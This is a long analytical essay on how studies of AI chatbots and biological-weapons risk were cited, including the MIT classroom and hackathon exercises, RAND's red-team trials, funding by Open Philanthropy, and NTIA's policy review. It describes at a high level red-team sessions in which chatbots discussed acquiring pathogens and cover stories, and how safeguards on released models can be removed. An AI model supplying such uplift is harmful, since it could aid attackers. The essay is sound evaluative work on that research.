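- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that was not involved in the policy paper, cited the exercise in its own paper on catastrophic risks.

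On this point, all four documents rely on one session with about a dozen participants, though someone who read them all might think that several groups had found the same thing. Sandbrink's essay adds other support, including the historical cases, but it also makes the session sound more conclusive than it was. Sandbrink wrote that language models "enabled" the students to find details of four potential pandemic pathogens, which implies that the students could not have found them otherwise.

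The Center for AI Safety went much further, writing in the passage quoted in *Propaganda or Science* that chatbots can provide "step-by-step instructions about how a person could create" the deadliest known pathogens while evading safety protocols. Soice and colleagues had written that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and their students never got as far as asking for help with a protocol.

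Nothing in the policy paper overstates its source this badly. Soice and colleagues are also partly responsible, because their abstract predicted that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" and attached a condition that is easy to miss.

### Mistakes in the audit

1a3orn treated the policy paper as a guide to the general state of the evidence, on the grounds that many people in AI policy had praised it as good and thoughtful. A commenter checked the four people 1a3orn had linked to and found that all were co-authors. One of them then pointed out that none of the four had called the paper good or thoughtful. They had said they were pleased to have contributed and had complimented the lead author, who was early in her career.

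This was a careless mistake, but it doesn't affect the comparison of citations with sources. The commenter who found the mistake thought the paper was probably still an acceptable guide. The co-author also acknowledged "valid criticism" of the quality of the biosecurity literature the paper cited and of how strongly it had put the case, which supports 1a3orn's main complaint.

1a3orn also guessed, without checking, that the paper's other citations were of similar quality. Only about ten of the paper's more than 200 references concern biological or chemical risks. The audit did not examine the evidence on cyberattacks or influence operations.

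1a3orn also concluded that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, nothing in the chain of sources could have led anyone to decide that open models were biologically safe. This is nearly right. If the chatbots in the MIT exercise had refused every question or talked nonsense, that would have been some evidence against the danger. But the exercise could not have shown whether a chatbot helped more than a search engine, which was the question that mattered for policy.

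One commenter went through the disputed passages and found the claims about GPT-4 and Anthropic "a bit misleading", but did not think they "vastly misrepresent" the evidence, as 1a3orn had charged. The same commenter thought "more advocacy than science" was a reasonably accurate, if perhaps exaggerated, description of the field. The commenter's milder verdict on the policy paper fits the texts better than 1a3orn's. The sentence about Claude 2 is misleading, but the paper also quotes Anthropic's caveat and says that current models had arguably not yet reached the threshold for the most extreme risks.

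### Current models or future ones

Some commenters thought 1a3orn had attacked a claim nobody was making. One quoted a footnote in which Seger and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and make no predictions about the next generation. The commenter correctly concluded that the paper did not recommend banning current models.

Others complained more generally that supporters of open-source AI kept responding as if the concern were about present systems rather than future ones. One wrote that "nobody serious" believed current models posed a significant biological risk. Another replied that an author of the MIT hackathon paper had claimed that same week that releasing Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The first commenter disagreed with that claim but conceded that at least one serious person had suggested something of the kind.

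1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but also argued that the policy paper kept changing which models it was about. If the footnote is taken literally, the paper's claim is that developers should not release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, which nobody disputes. Yet in an earlier section, Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and asked developers and policymakers to act "now".

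Strictly speaking, these passages are consistent. A government can prepare for a danger without predicting that it will arrive, just as people buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. But how much to spend on insurance depends on how likely a fire is. By refusing to make a prediction, the authors avoided saying how likely the danger is, which a policymaker would need to know before accepting the drawbacks of a restriction.

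The abstract is harder to reconcile with the footnote because it makes a forecast, although a vague one, that open release may be too risky for some models "likely to be developed in the near future".

The poor performance of a 2023 chatbot can't refute a forecast about later models. But the paper supported its forecast with evidence about 2023 chatbots, so it was fair for critics to ask what that evidence showed. Applying it to future models also required evidence of a trend. Among the paper's sources on biology, the clearest evidence of one was Anthropic's statement that larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic had not published the data behind it.

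One commenter tried to fill the gap with an analogy. A person who wants to build a web app could spend hours learning how online, but it is much easier to ask ChatGPT, and future models will probably provide the same kind of shortcut to a biological weapon. The argument is plausible and doesn't depend on the MIT exercise. It is weaker for laboratory work, because ChatGPT can write the code for a web app itself but can't do an experiment.

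1a3orn answered that the audit criticized how people were arguing and was not meant as a case for releasing every future model. In 1a3orn's view, people were citing facts that would be just as true if open models were harmless. One such fact is that a chatbot can name dangerous viruses, since a harmless chatbot with a good general knowledge of biology could name them too.

One commenter said that nobody knew which future systems AI safety advocates would allow developers to release, and that this uncertainty was a large part of what worried supporters of open weights. The policy paper did not resolve the uncertainty, because its definition of "highly capable" contains no measurable threshold, and people could reasonably have disagreed about whether GPT-4 already met the definition. Another commenter complained that the definition comes only on the sixth page, so someone who read just the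 abstract might not realise that the paper was about models beyond those of the time.

A third commenter thought it was quite possible that open models more capable than GPT-4 would be banned within two years because of biological risk. No such ban came, and OpenAI itself released gpt-oss in August 2025, a few months before the two years were up.

### Citation laundering

Citation laundering is the charge that a weak or hedged claim gains authority as one document after another cites it, until readers take it for a finding. 1a3orn's audit described much the same thing without using the term. It can happen without anyone intending it, since each author may change a claim only slightly, or repeat it unchanged, trusting that the previous author checked it. 1a3orn also suspected a motive, because one philanthropic funder had supported many of the organisations involved, but the citations could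 have misled readers whether or not there was a motive.

The Center for AI Safety's sentence fits the charge best. It relies on a qualitative exercise whose authors said that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner reliably, but it states flatly that chatbots provide step-by-step instructions. The policy paper's sentence about Claude 2 fits as well, because "likely small today" became "significant potential" within a single document. The double citation of Sandbrink and the MIT exercise fits in part, because it makes one small exercise look like more support than it was.

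Most of the policy paper's other sentences on biology do not fit this pattern. The paper usually kept words such as "could" and "may", and it fairly described the background papers it cited on automated science.

The more common problem was an omission in the source itself. Soice and colleagues never discussed what their students could have found with a search engine, so an author could repeat their result faithfully and still pass on its main weakness. To notice it, the author would have had to read the exercise and ask what it had compared the chatbots with, as 1a3orn did. The policy paper could have warned its readers with a single clause saying that the students had no comparison group.

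The authors expected models to become more helpful, and that prediction has held up better than the sources they cited for it, at least for written tasks. But a legislator who checked those citations in 2023 would have found little reason to believe the prediction.

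## How RAND's interim and final reports were cited

RAND's interim report on its red-team exercise, published on 16 October 2023, gave examples of chatbots answering worrying questions. The final report, published on 25 January 2024, compared the attack plans of teams that had a chatbot with those of teams that had only the internet, and found no significant difference. Anyone who cited only the interim report after that date left out the result of the experiment. That would be a worse fault than most of those 1a3orn found in the 2023 policy paper, because few better studies existed when that paper was written.

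Few of the documents found in a limited search clearly misstate either report. The boldest misstatement came from RAND itself, in publicity for the study's null result.

### Examples without a comparison

In the interim report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest described their method and gave preliminary findings. In its summary, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, RAND states that AI can "generate concerning text" but leaves the operational impact to future research. RAND also warns that the kinds of attack that once failed for lack of information might succeed if AI tools could supply it. That possibility was a reason to run the experiment, but the researchers had not yet reported whether chatbots supplied any missing information.

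RAND described two of the examples in a newsletter. In one, a red team asked a chatbot how to obtain and spread a dangerous bacterium. In the other, a team asked for a cover story to help it acquire a different bacterium. The researchers did not publish scores with these examples or say how far the internet-only teams had got.

The newsletter acknowledged that it "remains to be seen" whether chatbots posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online. This is 1a3orn's question about substitution, and RAND had internet-only teams to help answer it.

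Both examples seem to reappear in the final report, where Mouton and colleagues printed extracts from two conversations held in August 2023. This time they checked the chatbots' worrying answers against public sources, including web pages the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote for the general public, and concluded that the answers mostly repeated what was already available. The interim report included no such check, so its readers could not tell from the answers alone whether the information was already public.

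### The first readers

Some press coverage made the examples sound worse than they were. TechRound, a technology news site rewriting a story from The Guardian, opened by saying that chatbots could give "effective advice" on how to hide the purpose of buying three notorious agents. In RAND's example, the cover story was for a single agent that was not one of those three. The three appear together in a separate conversation in the final report, in which a chatbot compared possible agents, so TechRound probably merged two examples.

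The word "effective" also had no basis, because the exercise covered only planning and nobody had tried the cover story on a supplier. Later in the article, TechRound did report that the findings were preliminary and that the chatbots had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), who ran the MIT hackathon, also cited the interim report twice in the paper they posted later that October. The first citation, which appears alongside one to the MIT classroom exercise, supports a general statement that misuse of biology could cause catastrophic harm before defences catch up. That statement does not depend on RAND's experiment.

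The second citation matters more. The hackathon paper says its results "echo" recent publications by other groups on chatbot-assisted planning of bioterrorism, but it cites only RAND's interim report. The word "echo" is fair, because both teams had got chatbots to discuss an attack. But neither team had published a comparison between chatbots and the internet, so their results agreed only on what chatbots would say, and that agreement could not make up for the missing comparison.

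RAND had not yet published its null result when Gopal and colleagues wrote their paper, but anyone who cites the paper today for its agreement with RAND should mention that result. It shows that a chatbot can produce alarming text without measurably improving its users' plans, although it doesn't refute the hackathon's findings, which came from a model without safeguards.

### Citations after January 2024

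Seven web searches and one preprint archive search, by title, report number and authors, found no policy paper, bill or consultation response dated after 25 January 2024 that cites the interim report alone. The searches did not cover collections of bills or policy briefs, so they are weak evidence that no such document exists.

Later writers who cited the interim report usually cited the final one as well. Some official reviews cite both, as do McCaslin and colleagues. Their 2025 reporting standard lists the two reports next to each other, so a reader who looks up one will also see the other.

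In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues accurately cited RAND's final report as finding that teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher than teams without one.

People who wanted precautions on open models had the strongest motive to prefer the interim report, so their citations are the most useful test of whether the reports were cited selectively. In February 2024, a month after RAND published the null result in its final report, NTIA asked the public for comments on open-weight models. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the government to prepare for biological risks from such models and to consider whether narrow export controls might be justified in future. It cited RAND's final report but not the interim one.

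The Center told NTIA that people with leading chatbots had not been significantly better at planning biological attacks than people with search engines alone, and that planning an attack is quite different from being able to carry one out. In a footnote about the hackathon, it noted that Gopal and colleagues had not compared their altered model with the internet. If anything, the Center gave the null results too much weight. Citing the RAND and OpenAI studies, it wrote that public information suggested current models "do not substantially assist" in planning, but both studies were too small to show that.

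Its case for precautions rested on other grounds. Models were improving quickly, and experts had scored somewhat higher with GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial. None of the small studies had measured how much a model trained specifically on relevant data, such as virology papers, would help. Machines were also taking over more laboratory work, and researchers could rent some of them remotely.

The last of these is the most interesting because it concerns the bottleneck. If a machine does the manual work, information makes up more of what an attacker still lacks, so a chatbot that was little help in 2023 could become more useful without improving. The Center gave no measurements of how quickly this is happening. Companies that rent out the machines could check their customers, and the Center cited a proposal for screening at automated laboratories.

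*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (Lizka, 2024) summarised the final report for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, the day after RAND published it. Lizka recalled probably sharing earlier claims about chatbots and bioterrorism in a monthly newsletter, and thought it important to "boost this negative result". Lizka also warned that the outcome was sensitive to who was on each team.

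The one clear omission is on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Its entry on the interim report has the wrong title and a summary that appears to be machine-written. The summary calls the report "early evidence", lists several worrying answers and describes the real-world effect as an open question. That was accurate in October 2023, but the summary leaves out that the same researchers later tested the effect on planning and found no significant difference.

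The site also automatically rates the report "High quality" because RAND published it. A preliminary report with no comparative results therefore gets the same rating as a finished study. Four other pages on the site cite the preliminary report, including one on the risk of biological weapons. Citation laundering could begin this way, but a single wiki entry is weak evidence that people in policy circles buried the null result.

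### The null result as proof of safety

People who think the danger is exaggerated can misuse the final report just as easily, by treating it as proof that chatbots are harmless. The same searches, with the same gaps in coverage, found no policy paper or bill that does this. The clearest example is RAND's own newsletter of January 2024. It said that existing models could not help anyone plan an attack and that the study "suggests that today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor. Its only caveat was that research should continue as the technology evolves. RAND's October newsletter was more careful, even though the evidence available then was weaker.

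Forum posts soon repeated a version of this overstatement. Lizka took the headline that RAND had found "no effect" from Habryka, who had used it for a similar post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Habryka's original title was even stronger, but the softer wording still overstates a null result. A reader of that post noted that RAND had tested models with safeguards, which is the point most relevant to open weights.

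DailyAI covered both reports and noted that the first had called for more research. It recalled that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had criticised the interim report for oversimplifying what it takes to make a biological weapon. LeCun had allowed that a chatbot might save someone a little time over a search engine, but asked whether that person would know how to do the laboratory work. DailyAI thought the final report had confirmed his assessment. The report was consistent with his view that chatbots give limited help with planning, but his main point was about laboratory work, which RAND did not test.

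An undated article by AI CERTs, a certification company, applies RAND's finding to present models, although the chatbots RAND tested dated from the summer of 2023. It also calls the eight judges independent, but half of them worked for RAND or Gryphon. Unlike many summaries, it does explain that the exercise measured help with information, not laboratory skill.

Some of these errors begin with the final report's key findings, which place attack planning beyond the models' "capability frontier". Mouton and colleagues took the idea from research on office work. In one study, consultants with a chatbot improved the quality of their results by more than 40% on tasks that suited it, but were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer on tasks that did not. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far beyond the frontier attack planning lay, that it might lie "just beyond", and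 that they did not know how long the finding would hold. Readers could still easily take the frontier for a limit that RAND had measured, so anyone who quotes the phrase as reassurance should quote those caveats too.

The later paper by Brent and McKelvey shows that the null result is not RAND's settled view either. They also argued that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create "a false sense of security". One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One man's success with explosives is weak evidence of how well people would do with viruses. But after their paper, a statement such as "RAND found that AI does not increase the risk" is misleading unless it gives the date and the study.

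### A correct citation of the pair

The interim report is the right source for how RAND designed the exercise, or for what people knew in the autumn of 2023. For almost any other purpose the final report is better, because it contains worrying answers as well as the comparison. A writer who cites both could say something like this:

In October 2023, RAND researchers published examples of chatbots discussing parts of a biological attack, without showing whether the answers helped more than the internet would. In January 2024, they reported that eight teams with a chatbot wrote plans no better, on average, than those of four teams with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It covered planning but not laboratory work, and it used chatbots from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards in place.

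Writers arguing about open weights should be especially careful to mention the safeguards. Claims about 2026 models, whether alarming or reassuring, need a newer source than either report.

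## Who paid for the studies, and the charge of motivated science

1a3orn's audit of the 2023 policy paper ended with the suspicion that funding explained why so much weak evidence pointed the same way. A grant-maker called Open Philanthropy had supported most of the organisations whose papers cited one another. In November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

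The funding record supports part of the accusation. Open Philanthropy paid for much of this work, directly or indirectly, and the two MIT exercises could not have shown that chatbots were no better than the internet. But no public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy asked for studies with that limitation, and some of its grantees' publications weakened the case for restrictions.

### Careless funding or bought footnotes

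1a3orn offered two explanations in *Propaganda or Science*. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models would help people make biological weapons. It paid for experiments, but through an oversight the experiments had no control group, so they could not answer the question. Policy papers then overstated the results, and a poorly supported worry spread without anyone intending it.

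In the second account, Open Philanthropy "got what they paid for and what they wanted", which was research just good enough to serve as a footnote in papers whose authors had already decided to oppose open models.

1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between. After criticism in the comments, 1a3orn made the essay's ending more tentative and agreed that a less deliberate explanation was a reasonable starting assumption about any organisation. 1a3orn's summary at the top remains harsher, and accuses Open Philanthropy of funding research that would reach the same result whatever the truth was.

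### What the grants paid for

1a3orn gave funding figures for five of the organisations and people involved. The table lists these figures beside the work in dispute. 1a3orn gave no separate figure for the MIT hackathon, which is in the last row.

| Work | Who received the money | 1a3orn's figure | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise | SecureBio, where two of the authors worked | About $1.4 million | The organisation's research |
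| Essay on AI and biological misuse | Sandbrink | $77,000 | The author's doctorate |
| Statement on biosecurity and AI | Helena, a think tank | $500,000 | The organisation |
| 2023 policy paper | Centre for the Governance of AI | At least $5 million | The organisation, over several years |
| Paper on catastrophic risks | Center for AI Safety | At least $4 million | The organisation |
| MIT hackathon | The research team | None | The study itself |

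The figure for SecureBio is right. Open Philanthropy lists a three-year grant of $1,420,937 for research on "reducing risks from advanced biotechnology", a description that does not mention AI. The other four figures are 1a3orn's own. 1a3orn also put the total at "at least tens of millions of dollars". The five amounts add up to about $11 million, but two of them are minimums, so the larger total could still be correct.

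The hackathon is the only case in the table where a grant clearly paid for an experiment with chatbots. Gopal and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that Open Philanthropy funded it. For the classroom exercise, the funding link is through the authors' employers, and an hour of class time would hardly have needed its own grant.

1a3orn missed Open Philanthropy's funding of Esvelt's laboratory at MIT, a larger source of support for the people behind both exercises. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a March 2021 grant of $1 million in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt’s Research (2021)*. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy added $2,648,881 over three years, mainly for the early detection of biological threats, and it later gave another $264,000. It also gave $451,571 to a non-profit, the Berkeley Existential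 Risk Initiative, for work with the same laboratory. These grants total about $4.4 million, roughly three times the SecureBio grant that 1a3orn found.

The extra money strengthens the connection but weakens the second explanation. Esvelt was given $1 million in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT was released, so nobody could have given it to obtain a footnote about chatbots. The stated purpose of the largest grant also had little to do with the subject of the two exercises.

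Open Philanthropy later funded tests of AI models more directly, giving SecureBio $18,550 for a website that tracks how well leading models do on biology tests. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a $4 million grant in November 2024 that SecureBio could spend as it chose. That page also lists about $4 million for detecting dangerous pathogens early, including a project led by Jeff Kaufman, who had publicly said that the hackathon needed a control group.

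### RAND and Active Site

RAND's red-team exercise was not among the sources 1a3orn traced, so 1a3orn's figures leave out RAND, which received far more than any organisation in the table:

- $5.5 million in April 2023, for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund.
- $10.5 million in October 2023. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, this went to several projects, including the same two, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China.
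- $14 million for biosecurity, covering policy and technical research and the training of specialists.
- $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, some time after July 2024.
- $2.5 million in May 2025, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

These Open Philanthropy gifts total at least $38.5 million. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend each one, and none of the gift descriptions mentions the red-team exercise. Matheny could have used the April 2023 research fund for it, but the October gift came too late to pay for the experiment itself, which RAND had run that summer.

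A funder that gives money to an institution's president to spend at his discretion has little control over individual studies. The arrangement also makes the money hard to trace, because the public record shows only which institution received it. To find out whether Open Philanthropy paid for a particular RAND report, a reader would have to look for an acknowledgement in the report or ask RAND.

Active Site's laboratory trial is also linked to this network. The Centre for the Governance of AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee that published the disputed policy paper, lists *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* among its own research papers. The listing does not establish who paid for the trial.

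### Politico's reports and the House committee's letter

A few weeks before 1a3orn's essay appeared, Politico examined Open Philanthropy's influence in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). It reported that the grant-maker, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was steering lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

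In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played an important part in shaping President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Grant records show gifts in April and October 2023 totaling $16 million, which is consistent with Politico's figure.

Politico's reports raise a concern beyond the quality of any one study. If a single funder supports the research, the policy paper and some of the staff who advise lawmakers, a weak claim can pass from the research into the paper and on to lawmakers without being checked by anyone who has a reason to doubt it. But neither report showed that this had happened with the biosecurity studies.

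In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. They asked how the agency would choose recipients, and complained that AI safety research findings were often self-referential and had not received enough criticism from experts in the relevant subjects.

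The letter was about the whole field, but its description partly fits the biosecurity papers of 2023. The policy paper cites Sandbrink's essay, and in a later version of the essay Sandbrink cites the policy paper and thanks one of its co-authors for comments. Gopal and colleagues cite the policy paper too. Both cite it for the point that people can remove the safeguards from a released model, which is true and which other researchers have tested. Researchers in small fields often cite each other, which is harmless when the cited claim is right but misleading when outsiders count the citations as separate pieces of evidence.

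### Unwelcome results

Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND is evidence against the charge that it wanted only alarming results. Three months after Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift, RAND reported that chatbots had made no significant difference to its teams' attack plans. RAND's newsletter overstated how reassuring this finding was. Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $8.5 million more in gifts that clearly came after the null result.

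This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money did not guarantee one answer. It is weaker evidence about how the funder treats unwelcome results in general, because RAND is a large institution and the later gifts supported much besides biosecurity. A small organisation that depended on the funder for most of its budget might reasonably have felt less secure.

Active Site's trial is another example if one counts everyone connected with the network. In its announcement, Active Site reported that AI gave no significant advantage before it mentioned the trend in AI's favour. It had preregistered its main measure, so it could not have quietly switched to a more alarming one after seeing the data.

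Published null results don't show how many others went unpublished. To find out, someone would have to compare the studies that Open Philanthropy's grantees published with a list of every study they began. Preregistration provides such a list, but most of the 2023 studies were too informal to be preregistered.

### Better designs

The designs had improved by 2026, when SecureBio's researchers compared beginners who used AI models with beginners who had only the internet, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. SecureBio staff had helped run two earlier MIT exercises without that comparison, though none of the new paper's authors had worked on either one. The new design could have shown that the models gave no benefit, but the study found a large one.

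Critics deserve only part of the credit for this. RAND had included internet-only teams in the summer of 2023, before 1a3orn's essay appeared. Sandbrink had also asked for careful experiments, and a later version of his essay specifically called for studies of how much AI helps "compared to using the internet". Some people supported by Open Philanthropy were therefore asking for the right experiment, and in one case running it, while others were publishing studies that lacked this comparison.

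This counts against the idea that the funder wanted studies without control groups. It also makes an innocent oversight across the whole field unlikely, since the need for a comparison was openly known.

### Disclosure

The researchers differed in how much they disclosed about their funding. Gopal and colleagues named their funder, and Sandbrink disclosed doctoral funding from Open Philanthropy. In the classroom paper, Soice and colleagues thanked members of the class and named no funder. The paper listed two authors as working at SecureBio, but readers would have had to look up who funded SecureBio.

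The classroom paper also involves an interest unrelated to Open Philanthropy. It recommends screening all synthetic DNA, and Esvelt disclosed on its first page that he was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, a Swiss organisation that offers DNA screening. He may well have joined the foundation because he believed in screening, but a sentence pointing out the connection would have helped readers who did not know what the foundation does.

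Open Philanthropy published its grants in a searchable database, which let 1a3orn assemble the funding figures. That openness is some evidence against a secret scheme. But a legislator reading the policy paper is unlikely to search a grant database for every organisation in the footnotes. The paper could have marked which of its sources shared a funder with its publisher.

### Funded authors on the other side

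A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher there wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited to argue that developing a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than acquiring basic knowledge. If Open Philanthropy was buying arguments for a ban, it had also helped fund the institution behind one of the best arguments against it.

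That paper seems to have had little influence on the people who might have welcomed it. 1a3orn found no mention of it on two forums popular with AI safety researchers, or on the institute's own website. The network had funded evidence on both sides but took notice of only one side's. This supports 1a3orn's complaint about the state of the debate, but much of the responsibility falls on readers and authors, who chose what to cite.

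Grantees also criticised each other. Kaufman, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded him, asked for a control group and agreed with 1a3orn that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk. One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted some of 1a3orn's criticism. People who fear for their grants do not usually write such things in public. Both Kaufman and the co-author, however, still thought the danger from future models was worth taking seriously.

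### Grantees' freedom to choose their topics

The most direct reply to the charge came from someone who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy. This person guessed that Open Philanthropy had never asked anyone to study open models and biological weapons. They could recall only one case of it asking their organisation for specific work, a project on safety standards associated with Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy co-founder. They did not recall choosing any project because the funder would like it. Some grants were for particular projects, but they thought the organisation had proposed those itself.

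This testimony is useful, but it comes from one employee of one grantee. The grant descriptions are broadly consistent with it, because most of the money went to whole organisations or to research in general. But Open Philanthropy sometimes set the topic. After inviting proposals for tests of AI systems on important real-world tasks, it gave FutureHouse $2,946,250 to build tests of how well language models can do biological research. Such a request specifies the question and leaves the answer open, which is how most public research agencies work too.

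A funder that lets researchers choose their own topics still influences the research by choosing the researchers. Suppose 100 biologists could study chatbots, and 20 of them think the biosecurity danger is serious. A funder that worries about the danger supports ten of those 20. It never tells them what to study, and all ten report their results honestly. Policymakers will still read ten papers on how chatbots might help terrorists and none on how much open models speed up vaccine development.

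Open Philanthropy filed most of the grants to SecureBio, MIT and RAND under biosecurity or the risks of advanced AI, and none was described as paying for research on the benefits of open weights. 1a3orn had argued that a serious case for restrictions must weigh the danger against what open models could do for medicine. A charity can properly spend its money on dangers it cares about, but a field funded this way will produce much more evidence about the danger than about the benefits.

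The same selection can affect the design of a study. A researcher who is convinced that chatbots are dangerous may see a control group as an expensive way to confirm the obvious. A sceptic would insist on one, expecting the comparison to show that the claim is wrong. If few sceptics apply for the grants or review the drafts, the people involved have little reason to insist on a control group.

Another commenter thought the problem had little to do with Open Philanthropy and came more from people trusting one another. Many AI safety researchers regarded biology as outside their field, so they accepted the headline results, as the commenter admitted doing. Secrecy about hazardous details also made the results harder to check. Trust and the selection of researchers could both have contributed, and together they explain most of what 1a3orn found without assuming bad faith.

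This kind of bias isn't limited to philanthropy. Meta tested its own Llama 3 before releasing the weights, and companies that sell access to closed models have reasons to publish alarming results. A funder's identity is a reason to examine a study's design closely, but it can't replace that examination, because a randomised trial with an internet-only group is informative whoever paid for it.

### Evidence that would show intent

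To show that Open Philanthropy deliberately paid for studies so that they could be cited, a critic would need evidence of what it knew and wanted when it made a grant. The best evidence would be the grant application for the hackathon and the reviewers' notes on it. If the reviewers noticed that the design had no control group and approved it because the result would be useful in a campaign, 1a3orn's second explanation would be largely right. That explanation would be wrong if the reviewers asked for a control group and the researchers later dropped it.

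A pattern across grants would also support the charge of motivated science. Critics could look for grantees who lost funding after reporting that chatbots gave little help, or for grant agreements that let the funder block publication. The gifts to RAND are evidence against the first pattern, but RAND is only one grantee.

The second explanation also holds only if Open Philanthropy wanted a ban before the studies began, and none of the grant descriptions mentions one. In the paper on the one experiment it clearly paid for, the authors recommended liability and compulsory insurance for developers who release weights. 1a3orn thought this would amount to a ban in practice, but a funder that had commissioned research to support a ban would presumably have wanted the paper to call for one explicitly.

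The hackathon team had considered a comparison with Google beforehand and decided against it, so the missing control group was not the simple oversight that 1a3orn first suggested. One author's remark about making the case clearer to policymakers suggests that persuading them was part of the study's purpose.

Wanting to persuade people of something one believes is not fraud, and the team may have had ordinary reasons for the decision, such as a shortage of time or volunteers. The author did not explain the decision or say whether Open Philanthropy knew about it. Knowing both would do more to settle the charge than counting more grants.

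## How reviewers and governments weighed the evidence

In February 2024, a few weeks after RAND and OpenAI published their trials, 25 researchers reviewed the case against open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that existing research could not establish how much open models added to the danger of biological weapons. Their interests differed from those of the biosecurity groups. Several worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face or Mozilla, which have a stake in open models or open software. The paper's acknowledgements name Schmidt Futures and two other funders but not Open Philanthropy.

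### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where analysts describe the likely attackers and the existing defences before deciding what to fix. They chose one study for each of seven harms, including the MIT hackathon paper for biology, and scored each study on six steps.

| Step | What a study should do | Score for the hackathon paper |
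|---|---|---|
| Threat | Name the attackers, their resources and their method | Complete |
| Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | Describe how society already protects itself | Partial |
| Marginal risk | Show what open models add | Missing |
| Ease of defence | Judge whether new or better defences could cope | Missing |
| Uncertainty | State the assumptions and doubts | Missing |

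The paper passed the first step because it identified a clear threat, untrained people obtaining a virus that could cause a pandemic. It got partial credit for defences because it mentioned that few people can assemble such a virus and that many people are immune to old ones, but it left out controls on materials and equipment. On marginal risk, it did not compare the altered model with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users had evaded.

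The score for ease of defence seems harsh. Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and compulsory insurance, but got no credit because they gave no evidence that these would work. An incomplete score means that a study does not, on its own, show that open models add to the danger. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that it does not make the study wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues did find a considerable marginal risk from open models when they applied this method to sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already caused documented harm. Researchers can count the victims of such images, but nobody wants to wait for the same kind of evidence about a pandemic. For biology, the fourth step therefore has to rely on trials and tests.

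In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cited RAND and OpenAI as finding that language models do not "significantly increase" access to the information an attack requires. Neither trial found a statistically significant increase, but many readers will take the phrase to mean that any increase is small, which neither trial could show. Kapoor and colleagues gave more weight to the possibility that a lack of information might not be what stops attackers, in which case governments would do better to intervene at a later stage.

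They acknowledged that their method cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, because it does not compare the added danger with the added benefits. They advised governments to consider further measures once researchers had reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. That advice puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This may be right, but it is a separate judgement that does not follow from the six steps.

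### NTIA's decision to monitor

NTIA used the same idea in its report to the president five months later, after receiving 332 public comments. It counted a danger as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The danger is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
2. It is greater than the danger from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. Future releases would add to the danger from weights that people can already download.

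NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

For biology, NTIA relied on a few of the sources already in the dispute. *Public Safety*, the online version of the relevant NTIA chapter, cites Seger and colleagues in its notes on the removal of safeguards and Sandbrink on the danger of untraceable distribution. It also cites RAND's final report for the statement that it "remains unclear" how much open models can provide beyond what closed models or a search engine can.

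Soon afterwards, however, NTIA wrote flatly that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet. That sentence's only note mentions a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure tool AlphaFold. "Unclear" was the better description, because RAND's trial was too small to support NTIA's claim and people in OpenAI's trial had scored slightly higher with GPT-4.

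NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the danger while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. Overall, it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to conclude that they would never be appropriate.

NTIA rejected restrictions partly because they would slow AI safety research and limit what the government could learn. Restrictions could also push investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. But a hands-off policy would have left the government less able to see a danger coming. Monitoring would let the government choose either policy later, although NTIA admitted that it would be expensive and that the government did not yet have the capacity to do it.

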